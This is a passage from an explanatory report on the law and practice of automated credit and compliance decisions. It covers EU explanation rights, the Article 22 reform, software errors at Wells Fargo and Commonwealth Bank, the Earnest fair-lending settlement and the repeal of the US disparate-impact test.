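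On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner read the ruling more broadly, comparing credit bureaus with AI systems that do the preparatory work for a decision, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. If that comparison holds, a bank would gain little by calculating the score itself, since the score would still largely determine what its staff do. Any objection would then depend on the facts, particularly how often reviewers depart from a score, which experimenters have tried to measure.

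A reviewer who actually assesses each case can also leave some applicants worse off. If Birch does not draw strongly on the score, the bureau has made no automated decision, so applicants Birch refused because of the score lose their right to have the bureau explain the logic behind it. They can still ask the bureau for the data it holds on them.

### The explanation a person is owed

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), when she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

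An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The company provided nothing more, but the Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing the ruling, accepted that it had complied. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna Administrative Court thought the company should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the answer.

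The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of the result it produced for them. Even if the process is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in clear and plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

Neither a bare formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. A page of equations and coefficients may not help a customer do either.

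The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. Ruiz, for example, would learn that the score was 641, that it would have been 702 without the payment recorded as 60 days late, and that nothing else in the file had so large an effect. Ruiz would then know which record to dispute. The American refusal letter listed the late payment but not how much it had mattered. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson reported that Apple Card staff answered, "It's just your credit score", which would fall well short of the European standard.

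A weakness of this kind of explanation is that the company chooses which change to mention when several might each have reversed the result. It could tell a 22-year-old that an older applicant would have passed, which may be true but gives the younger applicant nothing to correct. The duty to describe the principles actually applied should limit this choice, if someone can check the company's explanation.

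CK's case shows why checking matters. If the Vienna court confirms that the actual assessment differed from the one the company described to her, the company will have to explain the difference.

### How courts weigh trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a company's business secrets. The CJEU held that such a rule cannot apply to the right to an explanation, because EU law requires the competing interests to be weighed case by case and a member state may not fix the result in advance.

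A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must instead give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but the person should receive at least some information.

This procedure also lets an official compare a simple explanation with the secret formula and see whether the company told the customer the truth, even if the customer never sees the formula. The official needs enough technical skill to make the comparison, and the customer has to be willing to bring a case. Few people would persist as long as CK did over a phone contract. More than five years passed between her first court victory and the CJEU's judgment, which still left the Vienna court to settle what she would receive.

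### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would permit a firm to base a decision solely on automated processing, but only in the three situations that the law already allows. It also states that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

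EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. That change may matter less than it appears, because a firm outside the three exceptions would break the law under either version. The change to the contract exception would probably affect lenders more. A human can nearly always assess a loan application, so under the present wording a lender can struggle to show that automation is necessary. Under the new wording, the lender could automate more openly and would have less reason to employ a token reviewer. It would still have to give applicants an explanation and a way to contest the decision.

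A credit bureau might also be able to use Article 22's exception for decisions necessary for a contract. The exception refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which could mean the bank, so a bureau could argue that its score is necessary for the bank's loan. The CJEU did not examine that argument in SCHUFA's case.

Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted the change of form. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the change's apparent removal. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, confirms that the compromise text preserved the prohibition with limited exemptions. However, the compromise kept the easier contract test, at least in its preamble, which says that the decision may be one that a human could also make. A further draft from the Council of the EU (2026),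 from May, again words Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only when Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Parliament still had none on 25 October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), and its political groups were far apart earlier that month (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). National leaders had asked for a final agreement by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), but that deadline now looks very hard to meet.

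## Software errors at Wells Fargo and Commonwealth Bank that ran for years

The CJEU gave people a right to learn how an automated process reached its result, but a company can honour that right only if it knows what its software does. For several years in the 2010s, the American bank Wells Fargo and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) did not know what theirs was doing. Software errors led Wells Fargo to refuse help to mortgage borrowers who qualified for it, and CBA to leave tens of thousands of large cash deposits unreported to the authorities. Both programs applied fixed rules, not learned models, so an employee who read the rules closely could in principle have found the errors.

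### An inflated legal fee at Wells Fargo

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury set up the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) to reduce foreclosures. A modification changes a mortgage's terms so that a borrower who has fallen behind can keep the home. Banks that joined the programme earned $1,000 for each permanent modification and had to follow the Treasury's rules, according to *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022).

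Wells Fargo used a software tool to decide which borrowers qualified for mortgage modifications under the federal Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP). One input was the attorneys' fees for foreclosure, which HAMP capped. Borrowers who later sued alleged that the tool added the cap to the fees the bank had actually incurred, instead of using the smaller of the two. If so, it overstated the fees by the larger of the two amounts.

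This example uses invented figures and a much simpler test than the real one. A borrower with a monthly income of $2,660 owes $180,000 plus $14,000 in missed payments. The bank adds the legal fee, spreads the total over 40 years at 4% interest, and approves the modification if the monthly payment is no more than 31% of the borrower's monthly income. The actual legal fee is $2,000, and the cap on the fee is $2,500.

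| | Correct fee | Inflated fee |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fee | $2,000 | $4,500 |
| New balance | $196,000 | $198,500 |
| Monthly payment | $819.16 | $829.61 |
| Highest payment allowed | $824.60 | $824.60 |
| Result | Approved | Refused |

The error adds only $10.45 to the monthly payment, but that reverses the decision. The borrower would pass with either fee on an income of $2,800 and fail with either on $2,500. An error like this changes only decisions close to the limit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found a similar pattern when a different fault in a Wells Fargo loan tool miscalculated escrow, the money a lender collects for property tax and insurance. That fault affected 76,720 accounts and led to about 184 wrongly refused modifications, or one for every 417 accounts.

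### The failed correction

Wells Fargo learned in late 2013 that the tool was overstating the fees. According to the CFPB's order of December 2022, the bank reviewed the error and concluded that it did not harm borrowers' chances of a modification. The bank tried to correct the calculation, but in March 2018 it found that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer modifications to some borrowers. According to the law firm WBK, the bank had detected the error twice before it put a comprehensive fix in place in 2018.

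The CFPB did not describe how the bank carried out the 2013 review. If staff recalculated a few dozen ordinary applications, they might well have found that no decisions changed, because so few applicants are near the limit.

The OCC was examining the same part of the bank during these years. In 2011 it had ordered Wells Fargo to make sure it complied with HAMP's rules, among others, and in 2015 it found that the bank had not done enough. In May 2016 the OCC imposed a $70 million penalty, citing the escrow fault, and ended the order, but the fee error continued for almost two more years.

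Wells Fargo told investors about the fee error in an August 2018 filing, quoted in *Wells Fargo Error Kicks 400 People Out Of Their Houses* (McIntyre, 2018). The bank said that an internal review had found the error and that it was corrected in October 2015. That date conflicts with the CFPB's account, unless the bank considered the fault it corrected in 2015 separate from the one that remained. Fortune (2018) reported at the time that the bank had set aside $8 million for the affected customers. In November, the bank extended the period affected by the error to April 2018 and raised its counts of affected customers, according to a later Fortune report (2018). Two years later, shortly after a judge approved a settlement for 505 people who had lost their homes, the bank identified 741 more.

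| Date of count | Period covered | Customers affected | Of whom lost their homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018, Wells Fargo | April 2010 to October 2015 | About 625 refused | About 400 |
| November 2018, Wells Fargo | March 2010 to April 2018 | 870 refused | About 545 |
| Late 2020, class action | 2010 to 2018 | Only those who lost homes counted | 1,246 |
| December 2022, CFPB | At least 2011 to April 2018 | About 3,200 accounts | Not stated |

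The number of borrowers known to have lost their homes had tripled in little more than two years. Wells Fargo said there was no clear "cause and effect" between the refusals and the foreclosures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). That is fair as a claim about the total, since some borrowers would have defaulted again even with a modification, but the bank cannot know which ones because it refused to modify their loans.

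### What the borrowers received

Alicia Hernandez, who owned a condominium in New Jersey, defaulted in 2012 or 2013. Wells Fargo refused a trial modification and foreclosed in 2015. Three years later Hernandez received a letter explaining the miscalculation and a cheque for about $15,000. Until then, Hernandez would have had no obvious reason to suspect the software.

Hernandez and others sued, but their legal position was weak. The duty to offer modifications came from the bank's agreement with the Treasury, and in June 2019 the judge held that the mortgage contracts did not include that duty. The judge allowed an amended claim two months later, and the parties settled before any ruling on whether the bank had broken the contracts. Wells Fargo paid $18.5 million in the first settlement and about $21.9 million in the second, including lawyers' fees. Borrowers in the second group were due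 between $14,000 and $116,502 each for economic losses. The borrowers' expert had put the first group's losses at up to $50 million, so the first settlement recovered 37% of the highest estimate.

The CFPB found that the wrongful refusals were an unfair practice. By then the bank was paying about $77.2 million for the roughly 3,200 accounts, an average of $24,000 each. The order also covered car loans and deposit accounts, and its $1.7 billion penalty applied to all the violations, so the amount for the fee error can't be determined. The CFPB put redress across the whole order at more than $2 billion.

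Other errors at the bank had lasted for years. Between 2013 and 2018 it failed to consider about 190 borrowers for modifications because it had wrongly recorded them as dead. It also promised to waive a monthly account fee for customers who made ten debit card purchases or other payments, but counted only the debit card transactions. It wrongly charged the fee to more than 4 million customers.

Wells Fargo settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order gave the board ultimate responsibility for compliance but identified no employee who had built the formula, judged it harmless in 2013 or approved the failed correction. Its terms set it to expire no later than December 2025.

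### A missing transaction code at Commonwealth Bank

Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the government's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank (CBA) introduced deposit machines that counted cash and credited it to an account at once, so a customer could then transfer the money right away, even abroad. The bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) includes a statement of facts, agreed with AUSTRAC, that explains how the reports went missing.

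At first, the machines gave each deposit involving cash one of two transaction codes, 5022 or 4013. The reporting software searched the bank's records for those codes, picked out the deposits with at least A$10,000 in cash and produced a report for each. The bank tested this process at launch and it worked.

In June 2012 the bank learned that an error message appeared in its online banking service after cash-only deposits. In November, to remove the message, it began using a third code, 5000, for certain cash deposits. Nobody added 5000 to the list of codes that the reporting software searched for. So from 5 November 2012, a customer could deposit A$15,000 and see the correct amount in the account while AUSTRAC received no report.

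AUSTRAC discovered the problem through a suspicious activity report that CBA sent on 7 August 2015, which mentioned two large machine deposits. AUSTRAC looked for the separate cash reports on those deposits, could not find them, and contacted the bank on 11 August. CBA then traced the missing code, which had gone unnoticed for nearly three years. By 24 September, about six weeks after AUSTRAC contacted it, the bank had sent all 53,506 overdue reports.

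The late reports covered A$624.7 million, and about 95% of the machine deposits that the bank should have reported during the period. Of the late reports, 1,656 related to money laundering syndicates that the police were investigating or prosecuting, or to accounts connected with those investigations. A late report is much less useful to investigators because the money may already be beyond their reach.

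CBA had a second undetected error at the same time. In October 2012 it merged data from two systems, and the field that marked an account as personal or commercial stayed blank for 778,370 accounts. The bank's transaction monitoring, its automated screening of payments for signs of crime, used that field to determine which rules to apply, so some rules did not work properly on those accounts. CBA found this error itself in June 2014 and corrected the code by September, but took until October 2015 to fill in all the blank fields.

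### How AUSTRAC's case produced a A$700 million penalty

AUSTRAC sued Commonwealth Bank in August 2017, alleging more than 53,700 breaches of the law, according to iTnews' *CBA accused of aiding fraud with intelligent deposit machines*. Nearly all were late reports. The bank admitted these but argued that the court should treat them as a single course of conduct when setting the penalty.

The maximum penalty for each late report ranged from A$11 million to A$18 million over the period. If each of the 53,506 late reports counted as a separate breach, the theoretical total was A$589 billion even at the lowest figure. That was about sixty times the bank's annual profit, and no court could sensibly impose it in full. One omission in a computer program had caused all the late reports, but treating them as a single breach would have made three years of missing reports no more serious than one missing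 report.

The parties agreed on a penalty of A$700 million for all the breaches, and the court approved it in June 2018. AUSTRAC had described it as the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history. The penalty included A$125 million for the late reports and A$100 million for the unmonitored accounts, according to Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case*. The late reports made up nearly all the individual breaches but less than a fifth of the penalty, or about A$2,300 per report. Much of the case concerned human decisions. For example, CBA had introduced the machines without the required assessment of their money laundering risk and did not begin to limit daily cash deposits until November 2017.

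Justice Yates of the Federal Court of Australia accepted in *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018) that Commonwealth Bank (CBA) had not broken the law deliberately, but still regarded the breaches as serious. AUSTRAC and CBA had agreed that the late reports resulted from a lack of risk management, assurance and oversight, as well as the coding mistake.

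### Who owned the problem

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, appointed a panel in 2017 to examine how CBA was run. The panel's report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), describes how the bank tried to decide who should lose pay over the late reports. In November 2016, a management committee heard that it was hard to assign responsibility between the retail bank, which ran the machines, and the technology division, which ran the systems. There were few documents from the time, and the executives accountable for designing and installing the machines had left.

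As in Dana Ruiz's case, the difficulty came from the number of people involved, not from software that learns. Somebody introduced code 5000, somebody else maintained the list of codes, and each may have done their task correctly.

Laker and colleagues thought the committee should have considered the senior leaders in charge of the areas where the mistake happened, rather than looking for the individuals who made it. They distinguished responsibility for the tasks a person carries out from accountability for everything that happens in that person's area. On this view, the bank can identify who is accountable for the missing reports without knowing who forgot the code.

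CBA had not settled that question beforehand, despite its three lines of defence. Internal audit, the third line, gave the bank's controls against money laundering its worst rating, "Red", in 2013, 2015 and 2016. The 2015 audit attributed the lack of progress since 2013 to "a lack of ownership". The board's audit committee did not routinely receive the full Red reports and relied on summaries. Business executives, the first line, believed compliance belonged to the risk department, the second line, although the bank's policy made the first line responsible for the risks it created. The audits did not uncover the missing code, but if the bank had acted on them, it might have had someone whose job included looking for it.

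The board cut the bonuses of the chief executive and other top executives to zero for the 2017 financial year, and directors' fees by 20% for the following year. The panel favoured this kind of collective accountability, but the board acted only after AUSTRAC had sued. APRA also required the bank to hold extra capital, and lifted that requirement in 2022 after CBA had completed a programme of reforms, according to Commonwealth Bank (2022).

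### Why the errors stayed hidden

People usually notice a software fault because the program stops or displays an error message, but both banks' programs kept running. An inflated legal fee is still a plausible number, so Wells Fargo's formula processed it like any other. CBA had introduced code 5000 to remove a visible error, but its reporting software was designed to ignore every code that was not on its list, so it skipped deposits with the new code without any visible error.

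The results also looked normal. Wells Fargo's error affected roughly 3,200 accounts, or about 400 a year, probably few enough to go unnoticed among the modification requests that a large lender refuses. CBA sent AUSTRAC about 2.3 million cash reports during the period, roughly 68,000 a month, and the missing ones averaged fewer than 1,600 a month. The bank has since started monitoring its monthly total, which varied between 60,000 and 80,000 from August 2017. That check alone would probably have missed the error, because the shortfall was much smaller than the normal variation.

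The people who were harmed could not see the cause either. Wells Fargo's borrowers had missed payments, so a refusal seemed believable, and they did not know what fee the tool had used. CBA's customers had no reason to complain, and those laundering money wanted to avoid attention. The missing reports harmed the police and AUSTRAC, who could not easily notice that a report was missing when they did not know about the deposit.

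A successful test is weak evidence that a system still works after it has been changed. CBA tested its reporting process in May 2012, six months before introducing the code that broke the process, and did not properly repeat the test afterwards. Wells Fargo changed its fee calculation after 2013 but did not establish until March 2018 that the change had failed. More staff would not necessarily have helped either bank, unlike TD Bank, which had too few people to do the monitoring.

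The same kind of error occurred more recently at Starling Bank, a British online bank. Banks must check customers against official lists of people under financial sanctions. In January 2023 Starling discovered that its automated screening had, since 2017, compared customers with only a fraction of the names on the full list. Sanctioned customers whose names were missing would have come back as "no match", just like unsanctioned customers, so the results gave staff no warning. Comparing the number of names in the system with the number on the official list would have revealed the gap. The FCA fined the bank about £29 million in 2024 for the screening failure and for opening accounts for high-risk customers in breach of an agreement with the regulator.

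### Checks that would have caught them

The simplest check for CBA was reconciliation, or comparing two independent records of the same events. Each week an analyst could have counted the cash deposits of A$10,000 or more in the machines' own records and compared the total with the number of reports sent to AUSTRAC. Over the whole period, the analyst would have found about 56,300 deposits and about 2,800 reports. The deposit count would have had to avoid using the reporting software's list of codes, which would have left out the same deposits and made the totals match. CBA introduced a manual reconciliation of this kind in September 2017, two years after AUSTRAC's query.

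The agreed facts do not give the cost of this check. Two full-time analysts at an assumed A$150,000 a year each would have cost about A$850,000 while the error lasted, less than 1% of the A$125 million penalty for the late reports. CBA had invested more than A$400 million in its defences against money laundering since 2010, but that spending did not include this check.

CBA needed to put a new A$10,000 deposit through a machine after each change to the codes and check whether it produced a report. This would have taken perhaps a day's work. Re-running old transactions would not have revealed the error, because deposits from before November 2012 carried the old codes and would have produced reports as expected. A weekly count, which CBA now runs, would have been enough to catch the blank account fields.

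Wells Fargo could not have reconciled its decisions in this way, because it had no separate record of who should have qualified, but it could have checked a sample of refusals. If one refusal in 50 was wrong, the chance of finding no wrong refusals in a random sample of n is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 150 files. If a reviewer took two hours per file at $75 an hour, checking 150 files would cost $22,500.

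Checking the fee itself would have been cheaper still. The tool could get the fee wrong without changing the decision, so wrong fees were probably much more common than wrong refusals. If one file in five contained an inflated fee, reviewing 14 files would cost about $2,100 and give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the reviewer would have to compare the fee with the lawyers' invoices and HAMP's limits. A reviewer who started from the fee on the screen, as a hurried underwriter might, would repeat the tool's arithmetic and confirm the refusal.

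Wells Fargo knew in late 2013 that the fees were too high, and sampling would only have confirmed this. To learn whether the error had hurt anyone, the bank had to re-run every past refusal with the correct fee and list the decisions that changed. If it had kept the inputs, this might have taken a small team a few weeks. Assuming a cost of $100,000, that is about as much as compensating four of the 3,200 accounts. Repeating the exercise after the attempted correction would have shown that the correction had failed. Banks often require such repeat tests for models as part of model risk management, though the US guidance on models may not cover fixed rules like these.

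These comparisons benefit from hindsight. A large bank runs many automated processes and does not know in advance which will fail. If CBA had assigned two analysts to each of 1,000 processes, it would have spent A$300 million a year, mostly on confirming that nothing was wrong. A bank therefore has to choose which processes to check, and the strongest candidates are those that carry out a legal duty and whose failures outsiders are unlikely to report. CBA's cash reports met both conditions. Wells Fargo's modification tool came close, because borrowers could complain about a refusal but not about a fee they never saw.

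## Earnest's lending model and the fair-lending law

Outsiders also rarely report discrimination by a lending model, because each applicant sees one decision and the pattern appears only across thousands of decisions. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office described such a pattern at Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

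The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office set out its allegations against Earnest in the settlement document, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law, but agreed to pay $2.5 million to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Earnest judged applications in three stages. The first two included "knockout rules", fixed requirements that an applicant had to meet to stay in the process. Earnest also used a model's score as a recommendation on whether to lend and at what interest rate. The settlement defines an AI model as any algorithmic tool that Earnest used for automated decisions in underwriting, which covers a lot of ordinary software. The refinancing model began as a scorecard whose variables and weights people chose according to their own ideas of what predicts default. People therefore wrote both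 the college variable and the immigration rule by hand.

### The default rate of an applicant's college

Until 13 September 2017, the refinancing scorecard included the "cohort default rate" of the applicant's college, a US Department of Education measure of how often the college's borrowers default. Because the rate reflects other borrowers' defaults, applicants from the same college got the same points for it even if their incomes were very different. The state alleged that the variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

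Staff could easily have missed this, because the variable does not include race and is a plausible predictor of default. They also couldn't simply look up its effect by race. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination (the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, or ECOA), generally forbids lenders to ask applicants their race. A student lender therefore has to estimate race, usually from surnames and addresses, before it can compare approval rates by race.

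The state published no approval rates for Earnest, but invented figures can show how the effect arises. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In Group A, 200 applicants attended colleges with high default rates, and in Group B, 500 did. Without the college variable, the lender would approve 70% of Group A and 60% of Group B, and these rates would be the same for every college. With the variable, the lender refuses half of the applicants from high-default colleges whom it would otherwise have approved, which is 70 people in Group A and 150 in Group B.

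| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the college variable | 630 (63%) | 450 (45%) | 0.71 |
| After removing it | 700 (70%) | 600 (60%) | 0.86 |

US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of disparate impact. Lenders often use that threshold too, though no credit law sets it. Comparing only applicants from similar colleges, as New York compared Apple Card applicants with similar credit records, would not show the variable's effect.

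Under Regulation B as it stood until July 2026, a lender could defend a practice that produced unequal approval rates if the practice served a legitimate business need, unless the lender could reasonably meet that need as well by less unequal means. In this example, the defence depends on how many of the 220 extra people the lender would approve without the variable would default. With the profits and losses assumed for Dana Ruiz's bank ($1,000 on a good loan, $11,500 on a default), the lender breaks even if 8% of them default. If only 6% do, it gains $55,000 by dropping the variable and has no business reason to keep it. If 10% do, dropping the variable loses $55,000, and the remaining question is whether something else, such as the applicant's own income, could identify the same risk with a smaller gap in approval rates.

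Dropping one variable may achieve little if another carries similar information. Earnest's models also used the rank of the applicant's school, and the settlement bans both variables.

### Automatic refusal based on immigration status

Until 30 June 2023, Earnest used a knockout rule to refuse any applicant who did not have at least a green card, which gives permanent residence. It refused them before they had submitted a full application and without assessing their ability to repay. Regulation B lets a lender consider immigration status in judging whether it could enforce repayment, but the state objected that refusing applicants automatically created a risk of unequal outcomes by national origin.

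Such a rule is easy to write, but reviewers would find it hard to notice afterwards. It refused people at the first stage, so a test that covered only fully scored applications would have missed them. Because they never received a loan, Earnest also had no repayment records to show whether they were worse borrowers than anyone else. To see the rule's effect, a reviewer would have had to count everyone who started an application.

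### Models that nobody tested

The state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's rules required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending policy, but the officer never received any. As with the cash reports at Commonwealth Bank, nothing drew attention to the missing certifications.

Earnest also makes new student loans, a product it launched in 2019. The state alleged that Earnest designed the model for these loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. A model fitted this way can learn whatever was arbitrary or unfair in those decisions. If developers judge the model by how closely it matches the earlier decisions, copying the unfair ones improves its measured performance. Earnest removed the college default rate from the old scorecard in 2017, but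 the new model could still have picked up the rate's influence from past decisions.

### Underwriters without common rules

Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could in practice override the model on both approvals and interest rates, although officially a senior credit officer or a committee had to approve any departure from its recommendation. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them, and Earnest had no set way of recording overrides. An underwriter could give an applicant a lower rate than their score indicated because they worked at a top law firm, for example. Some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes.

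An underwriter who reviews files one at a time has little chance to see how a colleague treated a similar applicant, and without records a manager cannot compare their decisions either. Still, some of Earnest's staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages and raised concerns that colleagues were misapplying adjustments.

Human reviewers can introduce errors as well as catch them. Ruiz's underwriter had good reasons to follow the software even when it was wrong. Earnest's underwriters were free to depart from their software, and according to the state, this made the lending more arbitrary.

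### Refusal letters with the wrong reasons

The state also alleged that some of Earnest's adverse action notices gave wrong or vague reasons. When employees manually rejected an applicant, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out educational variables that the models used, such as the college default rate, school rank and type of degree. If the true reason was missing, the employee picked another.

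Suppose an applicant needs 600 points and scores 580. Compared with a typical successful applicant, this one lost 35 points for the college's default rate and 10 for income. The menu has no entry for the college, so the employee selects "insufficient income". If the applicant then finds a better-paid job and recovers all 10 points, the score rises to 590, which is still too low.

The menu and the model were separate programs, so adding a variable to the model did not add a reason to the menu. Commonwealth Bank's new transaction code caused the same kind of mismatch. The letter an applicant receives looks complete, and neither the applicant nor a manager who reads it can tell that the stated reason is false.

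Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, the application went to an employee who had no insight into the lending model and could do little more than guess why it had refused the applicant.

The CFPB had addressed both problems in circulars, which explain how it reads the law. In 2022 it said that a complex model does not excuse vague reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not choose the closest item on a sample list if it is not the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, and the current status of these two circulars is uncertain. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on them, because it comes from ECOA and from a part of Regulation B that the bureau did not change in 2026. Massachusetts based its allegation on those.

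### What Earnest agreed to do

DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains that an assurance of discontinuance takes the place of a court order. The Attorney General announced that Earnest would stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, but according to the dates in the settlement, it had already stopped using both. The new duties therefore mostly concern how Earnest would find future faults.

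Earnest must set up an algorithmic oversight team, with a chairperson responsible for fair-lending tests and an inventory of models. The inventory must record each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. Earnest must also keep a separate inventory of its knockout rules and designate a steward for them. It must test the models and the rules every year and after certain events, such as a new model or a credible complaint from an employee. Staff must be able to report suspected bias without repercussions, a protection that might have helped those who raised concerns in internal messages.

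The settlement requires Earnest to train its underwriters, control their overrides and keep records for four years. Earnest must also use interpretable models for refusal letters and be able to check the accuracy of every reason in every letter. This goes further than ECOA, which requires accurate reasons but does not require a particular kind of model.

Commonwealth Bank could not say who was responsible for its reporting problem, whereas at Earnest the state can ask the chairperson and the steward. The outside checking is lighter, because Earnest may review its own compliance without hiring an independent reviewer. Earnest could submit its first report as late as 330 days after the settlement took effect, followed by annual reports for three years. The Attorney General decides how to use the $2.5 million, and the settlement does not guarantee any of it to the applicants Earnest refused.

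### The end of the federal effects test

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" characteristics such as race, sex and national origin, but does not mention disparate impact. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board, which was then responsible for Regulation B, added an "effects test" to the regulation. The Board relied on congressional reports, including a Senate report which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. That report cited *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment.

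In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB, which took over Regulation B in 2011, proposed in November 2025 to delete its effects test. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, but the bureau adopted it unchanged in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

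Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. A lender still breaks the law if it designs or applies a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group. It would therefore be liable for using college default rates to keep out Black applicants, but not for using them only because they seemed to predict default, no matter how unequal the approval rates were.

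The CFPB based its main argument on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase, and the bureau did not think congressional reports could substitute for one. It also argued that fear of liability pushes lenders to balance their results by race, which may be unconstitutional, and could discourage them from using AI models that would expand access to credit.

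Critics replied that the Supreme Court had also accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans, which is worded much like ECOA and has no phrase about effects. The bureau answered that this section is accompanied by an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without such claims, and that ECOA has nothing similar. Critics also cited ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how intentional a violation was and so seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. That argument looks weaker, because a lender can also violate ECOA unintentionally by sending a defective refusal letter.

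The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, describes 50 years of consistent support for disparate-impact claims from Congress, courts and regulators, but the appeals courts have given less support than that suggests. The CFPB counted two appeals courts that had accepted the claims under ECOA, with little analysis, and two that had only assumed the claims were valid. One of the rulings accepting them was later vacated on other grounds.

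The critics' argument about the consequences is stronger. Many told the CFPB that intent is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. Massachusetts did not allege that anybody at Earnest chose the college variable to exclude Black applicants. On the bureau's reading, no one is liable under ECOA for unintended harm of that kind, so the rule itself creates an accountability gap. The CFPB acknowledged that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. The bureau regards the absence of liability for unintended effects as Congress's choice.

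The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), a civil rights organisation, sued the CFPB in Washington in May 2026 with three co-plaintiffs. Two of the co-plaintiffs sell statistical analysis and fair-lending software (Mayer Brown, 2026), so they stand to lose business if lenders test less. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. The publication expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second lawsuit in federal court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026).

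A victory for the plaintiffs might not help people whom lenders turn down before the ruling, because ECOA protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

### What state law can still reach

The CFPB's rule does not affect disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, so it would not help most student borrowers. They depend on their state's law and its enforcement. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as one of several state actions that followed a reduction in federal enforcement.

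Massachusetts brought all its allegations under its Consumer Protection Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. It based some of them on the argument that Earnest had broken state law by violating ECOA. The others relied on state law alone, so the federal change does not weaken them.

| Alleged fault | Basis of the state's claim | Effect of the 2026 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
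| College default rate | ECOA, and unfairness under state law | Weakens the ECOA claim; leaves the other |
| Automatic refusal by immigration status | ECOA, and unfairness under state law | Weakens the ECOA claim unless the lender intended to discriminate; leaves the other |
| Wrong or vague reasons | ECOA's notice duty, and state law | None |
| Inconsistent overrides | State law | None |
| No testing for disparate impact | State law | None |

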